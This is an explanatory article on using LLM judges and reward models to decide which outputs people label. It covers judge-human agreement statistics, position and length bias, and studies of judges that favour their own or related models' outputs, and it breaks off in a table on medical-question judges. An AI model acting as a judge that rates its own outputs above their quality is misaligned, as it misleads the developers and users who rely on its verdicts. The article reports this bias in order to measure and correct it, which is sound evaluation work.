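# Using model-based evaluation to direct human labelling effort for large language models

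## What human labels are for, and how a model's scores can direct them

A large language model produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. This first training teaches it grammar and a good deal of knowledge, but not which of many possible answers a user would want, so developers ask people. A human label is a person's recorded judgement of a model's output, which may be a pass or a fail, a score, or a choice between two responses. The person who supplies it, called an annotator, may be a crowdworker or a specialist such as a physician.

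Human labels take time and money, even for simple tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a comparison of people and models on hate speech in TikTok comments, puts a human label at 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at about a tenth of a cent. The price of human labels is also less predictable than it looks. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), in which people decided whether "they" in a text meant one person or several, reports paying crowdworkers a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers discarded some crowdworkers' work but still had to pay for it, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Each hundred took one to two hours. The same paper gives no price for the models, on the grounds that AI companies currently sell their services at a loss, so the model price in any such comparison is somewhat suspect.

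A team can usually afford to have a model score every output, but not to have people do the same. Using model-based evaluation to direct human labelling means using the model's scores to choose which outputs people look at.

### Where people come into the making of a model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the language model to imitate, for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. After training, they graded the models' outputs from 1 to 7 and said which they preferred, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

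A demonstration is a piece of writing, so only the rankings and grades are strictly labels in the sense above. Rankings have replaced demonstrations for much of this work because people find them easier. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good demonstrations are not always available and that it is hard for a model that imitates them to do better than the person who wrote them. Ranking also takes less skill, since someone who could not write a mathematical proof may still notice which of two proofs has a gap.

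A ranking breaks down into preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the one the annotator prefers. (Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs.) Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

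P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change them. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and comparing rewards across prompts is risky.

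Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one.

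Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted annotators' choices almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other, which was 72.6% of the time. When they split the annotators into groups, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people whose labels they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators.

The other source of automatic scores is the LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs or choose between them. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) sorts its uses into pointwise (one response, one score), pairwise (two responses, one winner) and listwise (a whole set in order). Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge can also return a written explanation, and a team can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt. The modes can disagree, though. A judge may score one response 5 and another 4, then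 choose the one it scored 4 when it compares them directly.

Reward models and judges can also disagree with each other. Meta used both to select good training examples for its Llama 3 models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports high rates of disagreement between the two. Meta kept an example if either of them rated it highly. That is reasonable for a filter meant to miss few good examples, but only a human label could settle which of the two was right when they disagreed.

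### Three purposes that pull apart

A team can collect human labels to train a model, to measure it, or to check the judge model. The same annotator may make the same choice between two responses in each case, but which items are worth labelling depends on the purpose.

For training, a label is most useful when its outcome is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for how much information a comparison provides to a reward model under the Bradley-Terry model. The amount grows with the difference between the two responses' features and is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. That factor is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0475 at p = 95%, so with everything else equal, the uncertain pair provides about five times as much information. Acquisition rules, which rank unlabelled items by how useful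 a label on them is likely to be, often build on this reasoning. But two nearly identical responses also have p near 50%, and a label on them adds little information because their features barely differ. Meta discarded such pairs when it trained Llama 3, keeping only those where the annotator had called one response "better" or "significantly better".

Measurement needs nearly the reverse, because the aim is to learn how the model does on the prompts it will receive in use, most of which may be easy. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains that testing a model on the points where it is least certain will probably overestimate its error, because those points tend to be harder than average. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes the same effect in classifiers, whose accuracy looks much worse than it is when the test contains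 few easy cases. It adds that other selection rules can make a model look better than it is, so a team cannot assume that the estimate is pessimistic.

Random sampling avoids the bias, but its estimate is noisy when labels are few. Kossen and colleagues show that a team can do better by favouring items with a high expected error, provided that it still draws items at random, knows each item's chance of being drawn, and weights the results to compensate. The random draw is essential because if a team labels only the 2,000 most doubtful items, the rest have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make up for their missing labels.

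To check the judge, a team needs human labels on items it would skip if it were labelling only to train the model. Suppose the team plans to accept the judge's verdict wherever the judge is confident. A human label on one of those pairs will usually confirm the verdict and add almost nothing to training, but without some of these labels the team can't know how often the confident verdicts are wrong. Teams usually get these labels from an audit sample, which is a set of items drawn at random for human labelling, regardless of the judge's score or confidence.

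Correcting individual labels is a separate task from measurement, although both compare models with people. A judge can get the average right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose a judge makes 10,000 comparisons between an old model and a new one, and wrongly picks the old model in 500 pairs and the new one in 500 others. The errors cancel, so the new model's win rate is exactly right, but anyone who trains on those verdicts still trains on 1,000 wrong labels.

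### The loop

Labelling usually happens in repeated rounds. In each round, the team generates outputs, scores them with a judge or reward model, chooses some for people to label, collects the labels, retrains the model, and evaluates it. The next round starts with the new model's outputs.

Human preferences need to be collected repeatedly because training changes the model's outputs. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike those it learned from, so Meta gathered fresh preferences on the latest chat model before each new round of tuning. It collected these comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in all. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts more complex over time, focusing on areas where the model lagged.

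In those cases people steered much of the loop. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a largely automatic version, which a team at the company Skywork AI used to build a family of reward models. Annotators labelled a "gold" set of preference pairs under a strict protocol, and a group of language models labelled a "silver" set, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair it got wrong, the software fetched up to eight similar pairs from the pool (the full set of items from which a team chooses what to label) and passed them to the language models. For pairs it got right, the software fetched fewer, and fewer still where the prediction was confident. The loop ran for eight iterations and gathered about a million pairs.

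The team used the human labels in this design to find that reward model's errors, choose which version of it to keep, and provide examples for the language models, but did not train the reward model on them directly. A gold set with so many uses is a poor final test because the pipeline has already adapted to it. The team also kept an internal human-labelled validation set as a sanity check, and its scores did not affect the run. Without some outside reference like this, evaluation can become circular, with people checking a model's judgement only against data shaped by the same model or a related one.

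### A running example

Suppose a team has 10,000 prompts with two responses each, one from its deployed model and one from the newly trained successor. An LLM judge has scored every response, so each pair has a predicted winner and a margin. The team's label budget, the number of human labels it can afford, is 3,000. That many labels would take 30 to 60 hours at the pace of the pronoun task above, but probably much longer here because annotators have to read two full responses for each label. The team divides the budget as follows.

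| Human labels | Which pairs | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Escalated pairs | Training |
| 300 | An audit sample from the 8,000 pairs left to the judge | Checking the judge |
| 500 | A random sample of all 10,000 | Measuring the successor |
| 200 | Another random sample of all 10,000 | Looking for unknown failures |

Escalation means sending an item to a person because the team does not trust the model's label. The other 8,000 pairs go into training with the judge's label, except those the team has drawn for measurement, which stay out of training whichever list they are on.

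Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 40% of the escalated pairs and 5% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 12%. A manager who looked only at the escalated pairs would think the judge close to useless, while the audit sample alone, with about 15 errors in 300, might be too reassuring. At a 5% error rate, 400 of the 8,000 pairs that weren't escalated would still enter training with wrong labels.

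The 500 measurement labels give a win rate near 50% a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, by the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval. If 52% of those labels favour the successor, the team cannot yet say that it is better.

The last 200 labels go to prompts chosen at random. The annotators still choose a winner, but their main task is to note anything wrong with either response, including problems that nobody thought to put in the judge's instructions. A failure that affects one prompt in a hundred has an 87% chance of appearing at least once among the 200 prompts. For a failure that affects one in a thousand, the chance is only 18%, so finding no problems is weak evidence that rare ones are absent.

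The team chose this split without a formula. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives an optimal way to spend a fixed budget when exact labels, human preferences and a model's own guesses are all available, but it covers the choice between kinds of label, not between purposes. Here, two thirds of the money goes to escalation because the team believes that the judge is mostly right where its margin is wide. If the team found 60 errors in the audit instead of 15, the judge would be wrong on about a fifth of the pairs left to it, and the team would do better to escalate more of them or fix the judge before training.

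## What people and automated judges each contribute

The team in the running example trusted its judge with 8,000 of its 10,000 pairs. Before using the judge's scores to direct any labelling, the team should test the judge against human labels collected for that purpose. The usual measure is the percentage of items on which the judge and people agree, but a judge can do well on it and still mislead the team.

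### Testing a judge on human labels

The test items should be a random draw from the outputs that the judge will grade in use. They should include responses from every model the team plans to compare, because a judge can be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*). Annotators should work without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might sway them. The team should also write and adjust the judge's instructions on other examples, or it will fit the judge to the test items.

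Suppose annotators grade 300 responses as pass or fail, and the judge grades the same 300.

| | Judge: fail | Judge: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: fail | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| People: pass | 27 | 243 | 270 |
| Total | 51 | 249 | 300 |

The judge matches people on 267 responses, a raw agreement of 89%. That sounds good, but a program that passed everything would match on 270. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade:

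κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.764, so kappa is about 0.53. Kappa is 0 for the program that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge.

Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake, missed failures and false flags, into one number. The judge caught 24 of the 30 real failures, a true-positive rate of 80%, and wrongly flagged 27 of the 270 good responses, a false-positive rate of 10%. Most of its mistakes were false flags, despite the lower error rate on good responses, because there were nine times as many good responses as failures. As a result, over half of its flags were false, and it overestimated the failure rate as 17% when the true rate was 10%.

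*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives how a mistaken belief about an automated judge's true-positive or false-positive rate affects the estimate of how often a model fails. For small mistakes, an error in the true-positive rate shifts the estimate θ/(1 − θ) times as much as an equal error in the false-positive rate, where θ is the true failure rate. If θ is 10%, a one-point error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate nine times as much as a one-point error in the true-positive rate.

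Both rates are themselves uncertain. Shen and colleagues put a range around each one with a Beta distribution, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and then updates on the counts. In the example, the 95% range for the true-positive rate runs from about 63% to 90%, and for the false-positive rate from about 7% to 14%. The first range is wide because only 30 of the 300 labels were failures. A team that worries mainly about missed failures needs more of them, and can get them from a weighted random sample that favours likely failures. (Labels of this kind can also correct the judge's average score, which is a later topic.)

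When the judge compares two responses, the team should also check whether their order changes the verdict, which takes only one extra call per pair. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each of 80 questions and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The team should not apply these rates to a current judge, because the models are now three years old and the answers were so similar that even people could not always tell them apart.

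A team can show each pair in both orders and treat a verdict that flips as a tie, or it can show each pair once in random order. Random order may be enough for measuring a win rate, where the position bias roughly cancels out, but not for labels that will be used in training.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. For example, one that always chose the longer response would pass every test that swaps the order of the responses. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

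The last check is to break the results down into slices by skill, topic or type of request. They are also worth breaking down by the gap in quality between the two models. In the same experiments, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart. A developer comparing a model with its successor is usually at the low end of that range. For the running example, the most useful breakdown is by the judge's own confidence. Shen and colleagues group items with similar confidence scores and estimate a separate error rate for each group. Small slices give imprecise estimates, though. If the 300 test items fall into eight equal slices, each has about 37, and an agreement rate of 80% in one of them has a margin of error of 13 points either way.

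### How often judges and people agree

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's choices with human votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. The public dataset had about 55,000 votes, and 39,716 remained after Xu and Sun dropped the ties. They gave GPT-5.2 each prompt with its two responses and told it to answer with a single letter, A or B. It agreed with the human choice 68.34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

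The best-known earlier figure is much higher. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of non-tied votes, while people agreed with each other on 81%. They ran a similar test on votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called.

| | MT-Bench, 2023 | Chatbot Arena, 2023 | LMArena votes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
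| Annotators | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Site visitors | Site visitors |
| Could the judge call a tie? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreement, ties left out | 85% | 87% | 68% |
| Agreement, ties counted | 66% | 64% | No figure |

The 85% and 68% figures measure agreement differently, so the drop between them does not show that judges have got worse. The 85% excludes pairs that either GPT-4 or people called a tie, as well as pairs where GPT-4's verdict flipped with the order of the responses. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, that left 859 of 1,343 votes. GPT-5.2 had to pick a winner on every pair, including the hard ones. Suppose a judge picks a winner on 65% of pairs and matches people on 85% of those, but would match them on only 55% of the rest. Forcing that judge to choose on every pair would lower its agreement from 85% to about 75%.

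Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On the Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with people 84% of the time and GPT-4 87% when ties were left out. With ties counted, the figures were 53% and 64%.

The tasks differed as well. Researchers wrote the MT-Bench questions and collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as an assistant. Many of the pairs were therefore easy to judge. The LMArena dataset covers 70 models and prompts that site visitors wrote. The change of annotators probably matters less, since GPT-4 also agreed with site visitors 87% of the time. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running both judges on the same pairs under the same rules.

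Part of the 2026 data shows why a team should check more than raw agreement. In the 5,360 comparisons that involved GPT-4-1106-Preview, an OpenAI model from late 2023, GPT-5.2's agreement with people rose to 72.05%. But people preferred that model 76.0% of the time, so a rule that always picked it would have agreed with them more often than GPT-5.2 did. The correlation between GPT-5.2's choices and the human ones was only 0.18, and kappa works out at about the same. If the reported correlation is the ordinary one between two yes-or-no variables, the figures imply that GPT-5.2 picked GPT-4-1106-Preview in about 81% of its comparisons, including two thirds of those in which people preferred the other model. A team that relied on GPT-5.2 would then have overstated GPT-4-1106-Preview's win rate by about five points.

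### Why agreement does not guarantee the right ranking

That five-point error is the judge's bias, the difference between its average score and the true one. Dorner and colleagues show how loosely agreement limits it. Let b be a model's true pass rate, p the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and q the share of bad outputs that it fails. Then

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

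The bias is the share of outputs that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails, while agreement depends on the sum of the two. In the example of 300 responses, the judge wrongly passed 2% and wrongly failed 9%, so agreement was 89% and the pass rate was seven percentage points too low.

If a judge agrees with human labels on a fraction r of a model's outputs, it is wrong on the other 1 − r. If all those errors go in the same direction, the judge's pass rate for the model is too high or too low by 1 − r. This can happen only if the model has enough bad outputs for the judge to pass wrongly, or enough good ones for it to fail. At 90% agreement, the judge could score a model with a true pass rate of 55% at 65%, and a model with a true pass rate of 70% at 60%. It would then rank the worse model higher, and collecting more judge scores wouldn't help. Agreement alone guarantees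 a correct ranking only when the models' true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so by this reasoning a team would need agreement above 99% on each of them.

This is a worst case, and GPT-5.2's error of about five points was far below the 28 that its agreement allowed. A bias that is the same for every model also leaves the ranking intact. But the errors may differ between models, particularly when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly and marks two models against its own answers. Both models also get those 80 right. On the other 20, the first model gets five right and the second gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks every right answer to those 20 questions as wrong and every wrong answer as right, so it scores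 the first model at 95 and the second at 85.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when there are two possible answers and the models get right everything the judge gets right. They also looked for it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, marked Claude Sonnet and a series of hypothetical models made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, marked ten leading real models, and their order came out badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. The running example carries the same risk, because a successor may be right exactly where an older judge is wrong. A judge can also favour its own outputs, which is another reason to measure its errors separately for each model.

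### When annotators disagree

The human labels treated as the truth so far also contain mistakes. Suppose that each pair of responses has a majority view, and that each annotator matches it with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². The 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench implies that a is about 0.89, and the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's annotators implies about 0.84. Even a judge that always gave the majority view would therefore match a single annotator only about 89% of the time on MT-Bench and 84% of the time on InstructGPT's comparisons.

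This model is rough, since some pairs are much harder than others, but it helps interpret the common claim that a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. Any grader with less random variation than the average annotator would show the same pattern. The comparison also favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had removed the verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

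It is therefore worth collecting more than one label per item on at least part of the test set. With a at 0.84, a majority of three annotators would match the majority view about 93% of the time. Three labels per item cost three times as much, so a team might collect them for only 100 of its 300 items, which is enough to estimate roughly how much of the judge's apparent error comes from the annotators.

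Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. One may like a short answer and another a thorough one, or two responses may be equally good and the annotators have to pick. The public dataset MultiPref has four annotations for each comparison, from crowdworkers with different levels of expertise, who also said whether their preference was slight or clear. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used it in *ResponseRank* to test whether disagreement carries information. They trained a reward model to score two responses further apart when the annotators agreed more about which was better. On RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, this model scored three percentage points higher than one trained in the standard way, and it matched the standard model with about 30% fewer preference pairs.

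Annotators' own reports of how strong their preferences were helped much less, with a gain of 0.6 points that could be due to chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices, which slowed them down for reasons unrelated to the preference. So, at least in this dataset, asking four people which response they preferred indicated the strength of a preference better than asking one person how strongly they felt.

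Four labels also help a team decide how to handle a disagreement. If two specialists choose one response and two crowdworkers choose the other, the crowdworkers may have missed a factual error, and for a medical or legal product the specialists' label should probably stand. If each group is divided, the responses may be close in quality, or the choice may be a matter of taste. Forcing a winner in that case would hide the disagreement and mark the judge wrong half the time. It is better to let annotators record a tie, and to report the judge's agreement both with and without ties.

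### Where judges help most, and where people do

Automated judges contribute most when the models differ widely in quality or when the judge can check an answer against material it has been given. People contribute most when the models are close in quality, when the task is too difficult for the judge, and when someone has to decide what a good answer should contain.

Even experts disagree about which responses are better. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, drawn from cases in their own careers. Six models answered each question, and two specialists graded every response. Each specialist ranked the six responses, scored them from 1 to 5 on a common set of qualities, and checked them against a list of five to ten points written by the question's author. Grading took about five hours per question and more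 than 4,000 hours in all. The researchers, who work at Sovrano AI, measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages zero for unrelated ones. Agreement between experts was 0.34 for the direct rankings, 0.35 for the rankings implied by their scores and 0.43 for those implied by the checklists.

The LLM judge in the study, DeepSeek v4-Pro, agreed with individual experts (tau of 0.47 to 0.51) more than the experts agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's more extreme scores. A simpler explanation, suggested above for MT-Bench, may be that the judge applies one standard throughout, while two experts each have their own quirks. Despite the correlation, the judge's scores were not accurate. On the five-point scale, it gave the best model 4.54 where the experts gave it 4.14, and the worst model 2.72 where they gave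 it 3.04. On the checklists, it scored all six models lower than the experts did, by one point out of 100 for the best and by nearly 11 for the worst.

The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, so a team could have relied on it to pick the best model but not to measure how much better that model was. The gap between best and worst was 1.10 points on the five-point scale in the experts' scores but 1.82 in the judge's, and on the checklists it was 24 percentage points for the experts but 34 for the judge. The researchers conclude that no automatic measure matches human evaluation on such tasks, which is a strong claim to base on a single judge. But people, not the judge, decided what a good answer must contain in this study, and the experts agreed most when grading against those checklists. That suggests a sensible use of scarce expert time: experts write the criteria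 for each question, a judge applies them to every response, and experts grade a sample to check whether the judge applies them properly.

A judge also has to see whatever the answer depends on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not answer from them. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price per square foot.

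The same gap appeared in a larger test on LLM-AggreFact, a public dataset for checking claims against a source text. The test measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. Annotators need the source too, because if they miss an error that a judge correctly flags, the test will count that flag as a false alarm.

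Giving a judge more source material does not always help it find errors. In one experiment, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that it found with the whole text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by two to five percentage points.

A reference answer helps when a question has only one right answer. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution to a maths problem in 14 of 20 trials, but in only three of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and could see its own solution while grading. A news article, however, can have many good summaries. Kumar and colleagues found that showing the judge the article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but that adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

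When a judge lacks relevant material, it does more harm if a model revises its work on the judge's advice. On an instruction-following task, a model's answers initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after the model acted on reports from a judge that had not seen the task. Telling the model to revise without a report raised the figure from 84% to 87%.

These results come from a preprint by a company, Hosho, whose researchers wrote down their predictions before each run. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they could test met the bar they had set. That gives reason to doubt the theory behind the predictions, but less reason to doubt the benefit of showing a judge the source, which was large for all three judges.

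### Choosing the test items with Metric Match

Expert labels are expensive enough that a team may be able to afford only 20 or 30 of them for testing a judge, and a random sample that small can easily be unrepresentative. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, propose using other models to pick a better one. Their method estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, in four steps:

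1. The judge and several other models score every item in the pool, and the team calculates the average correlation between the judge and the other models.
2. The team draws 20 random subsets, each as large as its label budget allows, and calculates the same average within each one.
3. It keeps the subset whose average is closest to the figure for the whole pool.
4. People label that subset only, and the correlation between their scores and the judge's is the estimate.

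The method assumes that a subset which misrepresents how the judge compares with other models will also misrepresent how it compares with people. The researchers tested this on existing human scores for tasks such as summaries, stories and medical texts. They tried five judges on 15 sets of scores, with between five and 50 labels and four measures of correlation. On average, the method's estimates had 18.7% less error than those from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In one medical dataset, 25 labels chosen this way gave the same accuracy as 50 chosen at random. At five minutes a label and $500 an hour, that would save about $1,042.

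The advantage is much less dependable in a single test. When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 84% of cases, but it did so in only 54% of individual trials. With 50 labels, it lost slightly more often than it won on two of the four measures. A team usually tests a judge once, so it can expect Metric Match to improve its odds of a smaller error only modestly, and mostly when labels are very scarce.

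A good correlation can also hide some of the problems described in this section. A judge that scores every response one point too high has a perfect rank correlation with people, and if all the models overlook the same kind of mistake, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, so the usual margins of error don't apply. Metric Match makes most sense for quickly deciding whether a judge is worth considering when each label takes a specialist's time. To estimate the judge's error rates in each direction, the team still needs labels on randomly drawn items.

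## Judges that favour their own outputs or those of related models

Developers often use one strong model for several tasks. The team in the running example might have used the same model to write training examples for the successor and to judge whether the successor beats the deployed model. The judge could then favour the successor for qualities that no user would value.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above their actual quality. It is hard to measure because a good model ought to prefer its own answers fairly often. If a judge picks its own response 80% of the time, it may be biased, or its responses may be better that often.

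### Separating bias from quality

One way to tell these apart is to compare the judge with a gold judgement, a more trusted estimate of which response is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the DBG score as the win rate a judge gives its own responses minus the win rate the gold judgement gives them. The gold judgement was the majority verdict of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), none from the families under test.

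In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own responses. It gave them a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, but the gold win rate was 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's responses 50.0%. Without the gold win rate, the difference between the two judges would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

The score depends on the opponent as well as the judge. Suppose that the judge's response leads by δ in true quality and that the judge adds a bonus b to it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula,

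DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

A bonus of one point raises the judge's chance of picking its own response from 50% to 73% when the two responses are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% when its own is already three points ahead. DBG scores from different pairings are therefore not directly comparable.

The gold judgement also contains errors. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 74% of the time and put the stronger model's win rate at 66%, compared with 63% from the human labels. The larger judges in the study had DBG scores close to that 3-point gap (2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.6 for Qwen2.5-72B), so their scores are weak evidence of self-preference. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7, but a score that high could arise without self-preference. A judge that chose at random would prefer its own responses 50% of the time, and if they deserved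 to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42.

Some tasks have answers that a program can check, which removes the need for a gold judge. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, multiple-choice and programming problems. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. On the other two tasks, the equivalent figures for the largest models were 81% to 89%. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Much of the apparent self-preference of strong models is therefore correct judgement, so a team that rejected every judge that often picks its own answers would reject some of the best judges.

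Self-preference is a problem when the judge's own answer is wrong. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong and its rival got right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. This is compatible with the 97% because such problems made up only about one in 25 of the cases where just one answer was right. Chen, Wei and colleagues suggest that people should review a judge's verdicts mainly on the kinds of task the judge itself does badly.

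Even a judge without self-preference may wrongly vote for its own answer. If it can't solve the problem, it may be guessing, or it may find the same mistake convincing whichever model makes it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's losing response with another model's losing response, against the same opponent. They counted as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to vote for its own response than for the replacement. They re-ran four earlier studies this way, including both of those above. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

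With the control, the larger model in the *Beyond the Surface* data also shows more bias than the smaller one. The excess was 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B and −0.2 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had been choosing almost at random. Without the control, the small model looked more biased because it gave its own inferior responses an average probability of 50%, compared with 22% for the large model.

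The control may remove a little too much. It matches two responses on whether they lost but not on how persuasive they were, and if the replacement response comes from a model related to the judge, the subtraction hides any preference for the judge's own family. The control also matters less to a team that trains on the verdicts, because a wrong label does the same harm whatever caused it. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. A judge from another family should remove self-preference, but it won't help much if the same problems are just as hard for it.

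*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs in which neither response was clearly better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses from 20 models to 100 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores, out of 10, were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged pairs that included its own response, once in each order. The researchers measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own response in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated response in both orders when other models had written both responses.

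Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. The responses in each pair were only approximately equal in quality, because the two scoring models' ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and any real difference that both missed would appear as bias. Still, a team can't assume that every judge favours its own outputs, or correct for this by applying the same discount to all of them.

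### Eight judges on medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from first to eighth.

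The main measure was Answer Rank Bias:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

If the other judges give an answer an average place of 4.2 and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1.2. Both places are for the same answer, so writing good answers does not raise a model's bias score. The pooled bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The average places in the table are calculated from the win rates and shifts that the study reports.

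| Judge | Place given by the other judges | Place given by itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
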